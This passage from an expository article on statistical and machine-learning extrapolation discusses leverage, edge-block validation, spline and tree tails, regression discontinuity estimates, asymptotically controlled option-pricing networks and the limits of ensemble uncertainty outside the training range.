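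Real measurements gave a similar result. Kepler's third law says that a planet's orbital period is proportional to the size of its orbit to the power 1.5, divided by the square root of its star's mass. The researchers fitted models to 1,881 planets that orbit within half the Earth–Sun distance of their stars, and tested them on 481 planets farther out. Linear regression on logarithms estimated the exponent for orbit size at 1.493 and predicted the distant planets' periods with an error of 3.8%. An MLP had an error of 61% with the same logarithms as inputs and 79% without them.

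### Does a model have to be exact?

*Exactness at Inference*, by Filipe Marinho Rocha and three colleagues, makes the stronger claim that a model generalizes outside its training data only if its representation is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. The model's parts, and the operations that combine them, must correspond to those of the mechanism, so that the two agree on every input by construction. A program that squares numbers meets this condition for x², apart from rounding, but a chain of straight pieces fitted to a parabola does not, however closely it fits.

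A ReLU network trained on |x| meets the condition if the kink is inside the range. Rocha and colleagues say that their criterion is not a theorem and could be refuted, for example, by a fitted network that stays exact on a curved function even when an adversary chooses the new inputs.

The main example is sin(x² + y²), with 1,200 training points in a quarter-ring between radius 1 and radius 2.2, and test points out to radius 4. A program that searched through combinations of basic operations recovered the exact formula. At 56% of the outer test points, x² + y² differs from a value covered by the training data by a multiple of 2π, so the function's periodicity is enough to determine its value there from the training range. The formula's error at these points was about 10⁻¹⁶. A group of six neural networks had an error of about 4.4 on the same points, although the function stays between −1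 and 1.

The search succeeded because the sine was on its list of allowed operations. When the researchers removed it, the search returned a wrong formula, with an error of about 0.02 on the training data. Like the features in the previous experiments, the list of operations brings in knowledge that the data do not contain.

Finding a formula does not guarantee good extrapolation either. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026) describes formulas that closely matched a trained network on familiar physical data but extrapolated poorly. The resulting formula depended on which operations the search allowed and how strongly it favored simple expressions.

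The criterion is too strict if generalizing means making useful predictions. The earlier polynomial fits to 1/(1 + x²) were inexact but still gave useful predictions some distance past the edge. The features with a frequency 2% too low were also inexact, but adding them cut the error by 90%.

*TabularMath* (2026) tested a later version of TabPFN on tables made from 100 families of school maths problems, where the correct test answers lay beyond the training range. The median R² was 0.76, compared with −1.67 for always predicting the largest training answer, but only 7.8% of the predictions were exactly right.

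Rocha and colleagues allow an exception for a network that levels off where the true function does too. Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* They gave 200 exact readings of a decaying oscillation to four recent models for tables, including TabPFN-3. All four lost the oscillation within about half a period past the data and settled near the true signal's resting value, so their predictions were nearly right far enough out.

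A model can predict exactly at every distance from the data only if it matches the true function everywhere, but an approximate model can still be useful if its error grows slowly over the distance where predictions are needed.

### Networks and physical laws

Physical laws are the usual example of successful extrapolation, but a model can predict very well without having learned one. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a transformer that predicted the paths of planets almost perfectly. When the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation.

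Design choices can determine which law a network learns. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on planetary motion learned a Newtonian model, based on forces, when its input was limited to two steps of the path at a time. When given long stretches of the path, it learned a Keplerian model, which describes the shape of the orbit. The short input suits the Newtonian model because, in Newton's mechanics, two successive positions are enough to determine the next one.

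Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, ask what physical laws have that networks lack. A network trained only on smooth fluid flow predicts turbulent flow badly, whereas the Navier–Stokes equation covers both. Dakhmouche and Gorji agree that extrapolation has no unique answer in general. To choose one, they consider only functions with an explicit formula and prefer those that satisfy a simpler differential equation, meaning one that takes fewer bits to write down. The sine, for example, satisfies the short equation y″ = −y.

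They blame the failure of networks on a lack of "structural variability", because a network combines many copies of the same kind of function. Their first proposition is that if all of a model's building blocks satisfy the same linear differential equation, some smooth function fits the data closely but is arbitrarily far from everything the model can produce. The written proof has a gap, but one can easily prove the claim by taking any smooth curve through the data and adding a large wiggle that is zero at every data point and that the model cannot reproduce.

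The proposition applies to polynomial regression, because every polynomial of degree d satisfies the same equation, in which its (d + 1)-th derivative is zero, but it does not apply to tanh networks, because the equation a tanh network satisfies changes with its weights.

Dakhmouche and Gorji also tested a network that adds up several sigmoid networks of different depths. Compared with an ordinary sigmoid network, it reduced the mean squared error outside the range from 1.17 to 0.08 on a sine and from 0.22 to 0.15 on a quadratic. On electricity data, the improvement was large for the shortest forecasts and almost zero for the longest. A sum of networks that level off must also level off, so this design cannot follow a sine or a quadratic indefinitely. On a tanh function, its error was about four times that of the ordinary network, whose plateau was already close to the correct continuation.

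## What this means for predictions near a boundary

The training data do not determine how a curve continues beyond them, so a modeller should know which predictions lie near or past the edge, measure how large the errors there are likely to be, and deliberately choose how the model extrapolates.

### Finding out whether a point is near the edge

With one input, comparing a new value with the smallest and largest training values is enough to detect extrapolation. With several inputs, that check misses what *Outliers and Influential Observations* and other statistics texts call hidden extrapolation. Dalhousie University's *Leverage* gives data on ten wooden beams, with specific gravity (a measure of density) from 0.406 to 0.604 and moisture content from 8.8 to 11.1. A new beam with a specific gravity of 0.60 and a moisture content of 11.0 is inside both ranges. But the densest of the ten beams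 are all dry, so none resembles the new one.

Leverage, the variance of a least-squares prediction in units of the noise variance, detects the problem. The general formula, h(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, takes a simple form for a straight line with one input:

h(x) = 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average input, so leverage is lowest at the centre of the data and rises with the square of the distance from it. Among the ten beams the highest leverage is 0.60. The new beam has a leverage of 1.23, which makes its predicted strength less precise than a single measurement.

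The statistics program JMP offers two leverage cutoffs, described in its *Statistical Details for Extrapolation Control Metrics* (2025). One is Cook's rule, which uses the largest leverage in the training data. The other is by default three times the average leverage, where the average is p/n for a model with p weights and n data points.

Both cutoffs can mislead. One remote training point raises the maximum, so new points that are equally remote in a different direction pass the check. Leverage also depends on the model. In the Dalhousie notes, adding the square of moisture to the beam model raises the leverage of the sixth beam from 0.15 to 0.62, because it is the only beam with a moisture content between 8.9 and 10.5 and a curve depends on it far more than a straight line does. Leverage covers only the effect of noise, so for a straight line it is low just past the edge of the data even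 if the true relationship bends there.

The distance from a new point to the nearest training point works for any kind of model and can reveal gaps inside the data, which leverage misses. JMP compares this distance with the typical distances between neighbouring training points. The result depends on how the analyst scales the inputs, and an irrelevant input counts as much as an important one.

Distance also becomes less informative as inputs are added. If ten independent inputs each follow the standard bell curve, two random points are typically about 4.5 apart, give or take 1. With 1,000 inputs they are about 45 apart, still give or take 1, so the nearest training point is almost as far away as the farthest. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) rescaled its Mahalanobis distances before comparing models with different sets of inputs, because raw distances grow with the number of inputs.

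The convex hull has the opposite fault with many inputs, since nearly every new point falls outside it. Measuring how far outside a point lies is more useful than only checking whether it is outside. For studies of what would happen if people's exposure to pollutants changed, *Everything all at once* describes such a measure from Antonelli and Zigler. They divide the distance from the changed point to the hull by the total distance the point moved, and treat a ratio below 0.1 as minimal extrapolation.

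### Testing a model at the edge

A point chosen at random from the data usually has neighbours on both sides, so a test on such points mostly measures interpolation. Suppose ten lakes have phosphorus levels x of 10, 20, …, 100, and their algae levels y follow y = 100x/(50 + x) exactly. This curve rises steeply at first and levels off toward 100. An analyst who does not know the formula fits a straight line.

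If the analyst leaves out one lake at a time, refits the line and predicts the missing lake, the average error is 4.4. The analyst could instead leave out the three lakes with the most phosphorus, fit the line to the other seven, and predict those three. The table compares the errors from both methods with the errors of the line fitted to all ten lakes when it predicts three new lakes, with phosphorus levels of 110, 120 and 130.

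| Distance past the data used for the fit | Held-out lakes (80, 90, 100) | New lakes (110, 120, 130) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| 20 | 11.0 | 11.8 |
| 30 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Average | 11.1 | 11.9 |

The test on the outermost block gives an error close to the real one, while the test on single lakes underestimates it by a factor of almost three. Nearly half of the single-lake estimate of 4.4 comes from the lakes at 10 and 100, where leaving out one lake already means extrapolating. After the test, the analyst should fit the final model to all ten lakes, because the outermost ones matter most for predictions beyond them.

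*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) shows the same contrast in real measurements at five settings: −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1. The researchers withheld the measurement at each setting in turn and predicted it from a line fitted to the other four. The typical error was 1.4 to 1.6 standard errors for the three inner settings and 3.0 for the two ends. They attribute the doubling to the leverage of a line, but leverage explains only part of it, because noise alone would make the end errors about 1.4 times as large as the error in the middle. Some curvature in the true response would explain the rest.

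Maps of the environment have the same problem in two dimensions. Ecologists often have many measurements from a few well-studied areas and need predictions for everywhere else. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a study of two global maps. For the abundance of nematodes (small worms), R² was 0.46 when the test points were random and 0.19 when they were geographically separate from the training points. For a leaf trait, R² fell from 0.62 to 0.30.

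Testing on separate blocks can also overestimate the error. If the measurements are spread randomly over the whole area, most of the map is close to a measurement, so predicting distant blocks is harder than the real task. Linnenbrink and colleagues therefore recommend matching the test to the predictions. One method is to measure how far each place on the map is from its nearest measurement, then divide the data so that the held-out points are at similar distances from the points used for fitting. Likewise, with one input, if predictions will reach 10% past the range, the held-out block should be about that wide.

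It also matters whether the boundary is defined by the inputs or the outputs. *TabularMath* held out the rows with the largest outputs. In 96% of the test cases built from school maths problems, the correct answer was above every training answer, but in 82% of them every input was within its training range. Such a test measures whether a model can predict unusually large outputs, which is different from whether it can handle unfamiliar inputs.

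R² can also mislead on a narrow block, because it divides the error by the variation of the true values, which is small there. *Skaling* (2026) studies formulas that predict a language model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. It tests the formulas separately on random interior points, on larger models, on more data, and on both together. It reports the average percentage error for all four tests, but R² only for the interior points.

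An edge block is still part of the data. It yields a good estimate for the lakes because their curve bends past 100 in much the same way as before it. No test on these ten lakes could reveal an abrupt change in the relationship at 105. Readings from a strip past the edge, as in the previous section's experiments, are better evidence when available.

### Choosing the tail

Every model extrapolates beyond its data in some way, whether or not anyone chose how. The table shows the predictions for the lakes at 130 and 300 under several kinds of extrapolation.

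| Tail | At 130 | At 300 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 72 | 86 |
| Constant, equal to the last reading | 67 | 67 |
| Straight line through the last two readings | 74 | 114 |
| Straight line fitted to all ten readings | 88 | 177 |
| Quadratic fitted to all ten readings | 62 | −137 |

A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes and predicts the average training output in each. The outermost boxes extend without limit, so the prediction stays the same however far the input moves beyond the data. A random forest averages many trees, so its predictions also become constant far enough out. A constant prediction is right if the true function has levelled off at the edge, but if a trend continues, every prediction past the edge is wrong in the same direction. The constant is the average output near the edge, whereas networks with many inputs tend to drift toward the average of the whole dataset.

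A cubic spline consists of cubic polynomials joined at points called knots, with matching slopes and curvature. An ordinary cubic spline remains cubic beyond the outermost knots, while a natural (or restricted) cubic spline is straight there. According to SAS's *Shared Concepts and Topics*, this restriction removes four adjustable weights from the model. According to Stanford University's *Splines* lecture notes, it makes predictions more stable.

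A smoothing spline has a knot at each data point and balances closeness to the data against a penalty on bending. Bending beyond the last data point would add to the penalty without improving the fit, so the curve is always linear there, according to *Splines*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University.

A straight tail continues the slope at the edge of the data. For the lakes, this works well at a phosphorus level of 130, but at 240 the line through the last two readings passes 100, and the true curve never gets that high. Two points would also be far too few to set the slope if the readings were noisy. Local linear regression instead fits a line to the data within a distance of the edge that the analyst chooses. A wider window averages out more noise but follows a bending curve less closely.

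Buriticá and Engelke propose a method that estimates the shape of the tail from the most extreme readings. In *Progression* (2024), they compared it with three other methods on simulated datasets of 1,000 readings. Ordinary random forests did worst under every shift they tried, and forests with local linear fits did much better. Their method and another called engression did better still on that example, but engression seemed to underestimate the slope of a cubic, and their method overestimated the slope of a quadratic.

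Engression relies on an unusual assumption about noise, which *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* calls pre-additive. This model adds noise to the input before applying the function, so y = g(x + η). Near the edge of the data, x + η sometimes falls past the edge, so some readings contain information about g there. If the noise is added after the function, as in y = f(x) + ε, the spread of the readings contains no information about f past the edge.

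An analyst can choose a model that never predicts an impossible value. If the output is a share between 0 and 1, the analyst can fit a straight line for a score z and convert it with e^z/(1 + e^z). If the output is a positive amount y, modeling its logarithm rules out negative predictions such as the lake quadratic's −137. Predictions within the possible range can still be wrong. If the share of lakes with algae blooms levels off at 0.6, a line in z that keeps rising will still move the prediction toward 1.

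**Known functional forms.** When theory supplies the formula, as with 1/(a + bx²) earlier, only a few constants have to be estimated from the data. A formula that is roughly right can also help. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* found that models based on engineering theory were biased inside the range of the data but generally transferred better outside it, where pure machine learning failed.

A formula chosen only because it fits the data has no theory to support it. *SURFACEBENCH* (2025) tested programs that search for equations of surfaces. The programs used inputs between −5 and 5 to find formulas, which were then tested on inputs from −10 to −5 or from 5 to 10. Many of the formulas fitted well in the first region and poorly in the second. The largest gap between the true and predicted surfaces often grew much more than the average gap, so part of the error came from local breakdowns.

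### Regression discontinuity: an estimate made at two edges

Some studies need a prediction exactly at the edge of the data. For example, a school system might send every pupil who scores below a threshold to summer school. Pupils just below and just above the threshold are nearly alike, so a jump in later scores at the threshold can be attributed to the programme. A regression discontinuity analysis fits one curve to the pupils below the threshold and another to those above it, then takes the difference between the curves at the threshold. The threshold is an edge of both datasets, where the variance of a polynomial fit is highest.

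Economists often used polynomials of degree 3 or more for these curves. *Why High-Order Polynomials Should Not Be Used in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Gelman and Imbens, 2014) gives three reasons against this.

Their first reason is noise. The value of a fitted polynomial at the threshold is a weighted average of the outcomes, and the weights depend only on the inputs, so an analyst can inspect them before looking at any outcome. In one summer-school dataset, 45,906 pupils were above the threshold. The weights average 1 by definition, and the pupil farthest from the threshold should have a weight near zero. The second column of the table gives that pupil's actual weight.

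| Fit | Weight of the farthest pupil | Estimated effect | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 1 | −4.5 | −0.167 | 49% |
| Degree 2 | 17.1 | 0.079 | 34% |
| Degree 3 | −16.3 | 0.112 | 21% |
| Degree 4 | 8.3 | 0.077 | 14% |
| Degree 5 | −3.7 | 0.069 | 11% |
| Degree 6 | 1.3 | 0.104 | 11% |
| Local line | 0 | 0.080 | 7% |
| Local quadratic | 0 | 0.063 | 7% |

The two local fits use only pupils within 27.6 points of the threshold.

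The third column shows the second problem, sensitivity to the degree. The standard errors are between 0.008 and 0.018, so they do not reflect how much the estimates depend on the degree. Much of the variation comes from the straight line, which fits badly. In a second dataset of 70,831 pupils, the estimates for degrees 2 to 6 range from 0.164 to 0.209, and the two local estimates fall within it.

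The last column comes from a test on different data, the earnings of 15,992 people. Gelman and Imbens picked 5,000 random thresholds where nothing had happened and counted how often a 95% confidence interval excluded zero, which should be 5% of the time. The lowest degrees give the most false positives because a low-degree curve fitted to the whole range isn't flexible enough to match the true value at the threshold. Raising the degree reduces that error but adds noise. Degree 6 still gave more false positives than the local line, and its median standard error was 1.09, compared with 0.46 for the local line.

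In a comment with the same title, Albada (2025) re-examined two of these arguments from the version that Gelman and Imbens published in a journal in 2019. Albada found that the extreme weights arise where there are few observations, so they usually contribute little to the estimate. Albada also found that local fits can produce too many false positives, even when the analyst follows best practice, and that the problem gets worse with more data. It probably gets worse because extra data shrink the standard error faster than the error from the curve's shape.

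Gelman and Imbens (2025) reply in *Stable Adjustments in Regression Discontinuity*, where they quote and agree with Albada's conclusion that their results depend on context and interpretation. One of their two added pieces of advice is to choose the weights directly to minimise the largest possible bias, instead of choosing a polynomial and accepting whatever weights it implies. This requires the analyst to state openly an assumed limit on how sharply the true curve can bend. Ghosh, Imbens and Wager (2025) develop a related method in *PLRD*. In simulations modelled on well-known studies, they found that commonly used intervals were either too narrow or wider than necessary.

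The other advice is to adjust for variables besides the one that defines the threshold. One study compared how long political candidates lived after narrowly winning or losing but did not adjust for their age, an omission that a more stable curve at the edge would not have fixed. Adding age raised the share of variation the regression explained from 1% to 35%.

A reader asked Gelman whether natural cubic splines would solve the problem, since their tails are straight. Gelman (*In which we answer some questions about regression discontinuity designs*, 2023) preferred to fit a smooth curve to a narrower range of data. He had seen many analyses in which the jump at the threshold merely cancelled a sharp swing of the fitted curve in the opposite direction.

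### Pricing options outside the training range

Banks use slow numerical methods to price some derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or an interest rate. A neural network can learn these prices from examples and then reproduce them quickly. Banks also run stress tests to estimate what their contracts would be worth under extreme market conditions, which often fall outside the network's training range.

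One remedy is to train on a wider range, but Antonov objects that nobody knows in advance how wide it must be, that a wider range needs more training examples, and that the network would probably fit ordinary conditions less well. Pricing has an advantage over most prediction problems because theory often predicts how prices behave at the extremes. A call option, for example, is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike. Ignoring interest, it is worth about the share price minus the strike when the share price is far above the strike, and almost nothing when the share price is far below it.

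Antonov, Konikov and Piterbarg (2020), in *Neural Networks with Asymptotics Control*, build this knowledge into the model in two steps:

1. They construct a spline that has the same tails as the pricing function, in as many input dimensions as necessary.
2. They train a network on what remains after subtracting the spline. The last part of this network adds up bell-shaped bumps, whose centres and widths come from smaller networks. Limits on the centres and widths ensure that the sum is zero beyond a chosen distance.

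The predicted option price is the sum of the spline and the network's output. Far from the training region, only the spline contributes, so the prediction follows the known tail regardless of how the training went. The method was tested on SABR, a model of interest-rate options whose true values could be calculated for comparison. According to *Setting boundaries for neural networks*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, the method works for any function with known tails in some dimensions, and Antonov thought it best suited to slow calculations with a reasonable number of inputs.

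Routray and Hientzsch (2024), in *Enforcing Asymptotic Behavior with DNNs for Approximation and Regression in Finance*, offer a simpler formula for one input. Between a lower limit L and an upper limit U, the prediction is

A(x) + N(x) · (x − L)²(x − U)²/(L·U)

where A is a smooth curve that joins the two known tails and N is an ordinary network. Outside the limits the prediction is the tail alone. The squared factors make both the value and the slope of the network's contribution zero at L and U, so there is no kink where the pieces meet.

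One of their examples is a call option with a strike of 10, one year to run, and limits at share prices of 7 and 13. At 13, switching from the standard Black–Scholes price to the straight tail changes the price by only about 0.0015. If the limits were too close to the strike, the tail would replace a part of the true curve that still bends.

Routray and Hientzsch's method fitted better and converged faster than an ordinary network. At least in their first example, this result does not test extrapolation, because the training inputs ran from −10 to 10 and the limits were −5 and 5. The data covered both tails, and they estimated the tail slopes from them. Without data from the tails, the slopes would have to come from theory, and any error in them would persist at every distance beyond the limits.

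### How far uncertainty estimates help

An ordinary confidence interval for a polynomial gets wider outside the data because leverage rises, but the calculation assumes the model has the right terms. The ten beams show how much this assumption matters. The table gives the predicted average strength of beams with a specific gravity of 0.5 and a moisture content of 12, somewhat above the highest moisture content in the data.

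| Model | Leverage | Prediction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in both inputs | 1.0 | 11.4 | 10.7 to 12.0 |
| With moisture squared added | 10.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 to 10.2 |

The intervals do not overlap, so at least one of them misses the true average. The linear model accounts for 90% of the variation in the data, but its interval gives no sign that a curve fits better. An analyst can judge the uncertainty better by comparing the predictions of several models that fit about equally well inside the range of the data, though this covers only the models the analyst includes.

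A Gaussian process takes a different approach. It treats the unknown function as random and assumes that its values at nearby inputs are similar. In a common version, the correlation between the values at two inputs a distance d apart is e^(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where the length ℓ determines how quickly the function can change. With one exact reading at distance d, the standard deviation of the prediction is

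s·√(1 − e^(−d²/ℓ²))

where s is the standard deviation of the function's values before any data. The result is 0.47s at half a length from the reading, 0.80s at one length and 0.99s at two lengths.

The uncertainty therefore rises smoothly past the edge, as a user would want, but it levels off at s. The prediction returns to the average assumed beforehand. If s is 10, the 95% interval never extends more than about 20 on either side of that average, even if the true function is x² and the input is 100. Analysts usually fit s and ℓ to the training data, so the interval outside the range depends on the assumption that the function behaves there as it does inside. A Gaussian process with a built-in linear trend would have intervals that keep widening, but they would still account only for the kinds of functions the analyst allowed.

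Neural networks have no comparable formula, so practitioners often train several with different random starting weights and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Ideally, uncertainty grows outside the training range, as it does in Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes for the network trained on a sine between −π and π. In the same notes, however, the reported uncertainty is very low when a network trained on digits is given images of clothing.

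*Exactness at Inference* reports that ensembles of networks can agree closely far from the data and still be wrong. On sin(x² + y²), the disagreement among six networks was only 0.23 times their error at distant points whose values can be inferred from the training data using the formula's periodicity, and 0.24 times at other distant points. On a second target, 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin, the ratio fell to 0.09. Using the disagreement to estimate the error on this target would have given a figure about eleven times too small.

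Networks agree in this way because they extrapolate with the same shape. Suppose several ReLU networks fit x² between −3 and 3 and continue past x = 3 in straight lines with slopes between 5.5 and 6. At x = 10 their predictions lie between 47.5 and 51, while the true value is 100. The predictions differ by at most 3.5, but all of them are wrong by about 50. Training more networks of the same type would not help. The members of an ensemble that mixed ReLU networks with tanh networks, trees and polynomials would disagree much more, because they extrapolate with different shapes.

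The same paper also criticises distance-based warnings. On the sin(x² + y²) task, the test points whose values follow from the formula and the training data were on average farther from the data than the other test points (1.16 compared with 0.82), so a rule that rejects distant points would reject them first. This matters only to someone who has the formula. The networks were wrong by more than 4 on both groups, so a user who had only the networks would have been right to reject all the points. Distance is usually a useful warning for fitted models. In *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* (2025), prediction errors rose with distance from the centre of the training data and were larger where data were sparse.

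### Where new data help most

Leverage also shows where another measurement would reduce noise most. If the leverage at some input is h, one new measurement there lowers it to h/(1 + h). For the dense, damp beam, one measurement would cut the leverage from 1.23 to 0.55. Near the centre of the data, where the leverage is about 0.1, one measurement would cut it only to 0.09.

Collecting more data of the same kind barely extends the range it covers. If an input follows a bell curve, the largest of 1,000 readings is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and doubling the sample adds only about 0.2. Someone who can choose the inputs should place more of them toward the ends of the range, as the Chebyshev points do, and some beyond the ends if predictions will be needed there.

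Measurements past the edge of the data also reveal when a model has the wrong shape, which leverage does not measure. An eleventh lake with a phosphorus level of 55 would be 4 units off the line fitted to the first ten, a gap that ordinary noise could easily hide, while a lake at 200 would be 44 units off. Data from the region where the model will be used are more useful than data from an arbitrary remote place, particularly with many inputs, where no budget could cover every corner.

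A reading far from the rest of the data should be repeated at the same input. If a point's leverage h is near 1, a least-squares curve passes close to it even when the reading is badly wrong. The residual, whose variance is 1 − h times the noise variance, therefore stays small and doesn't reveal the error. With two readings at the same input, neither can have a leverage above one half, and a large difference between them shows that at least one is wrong.
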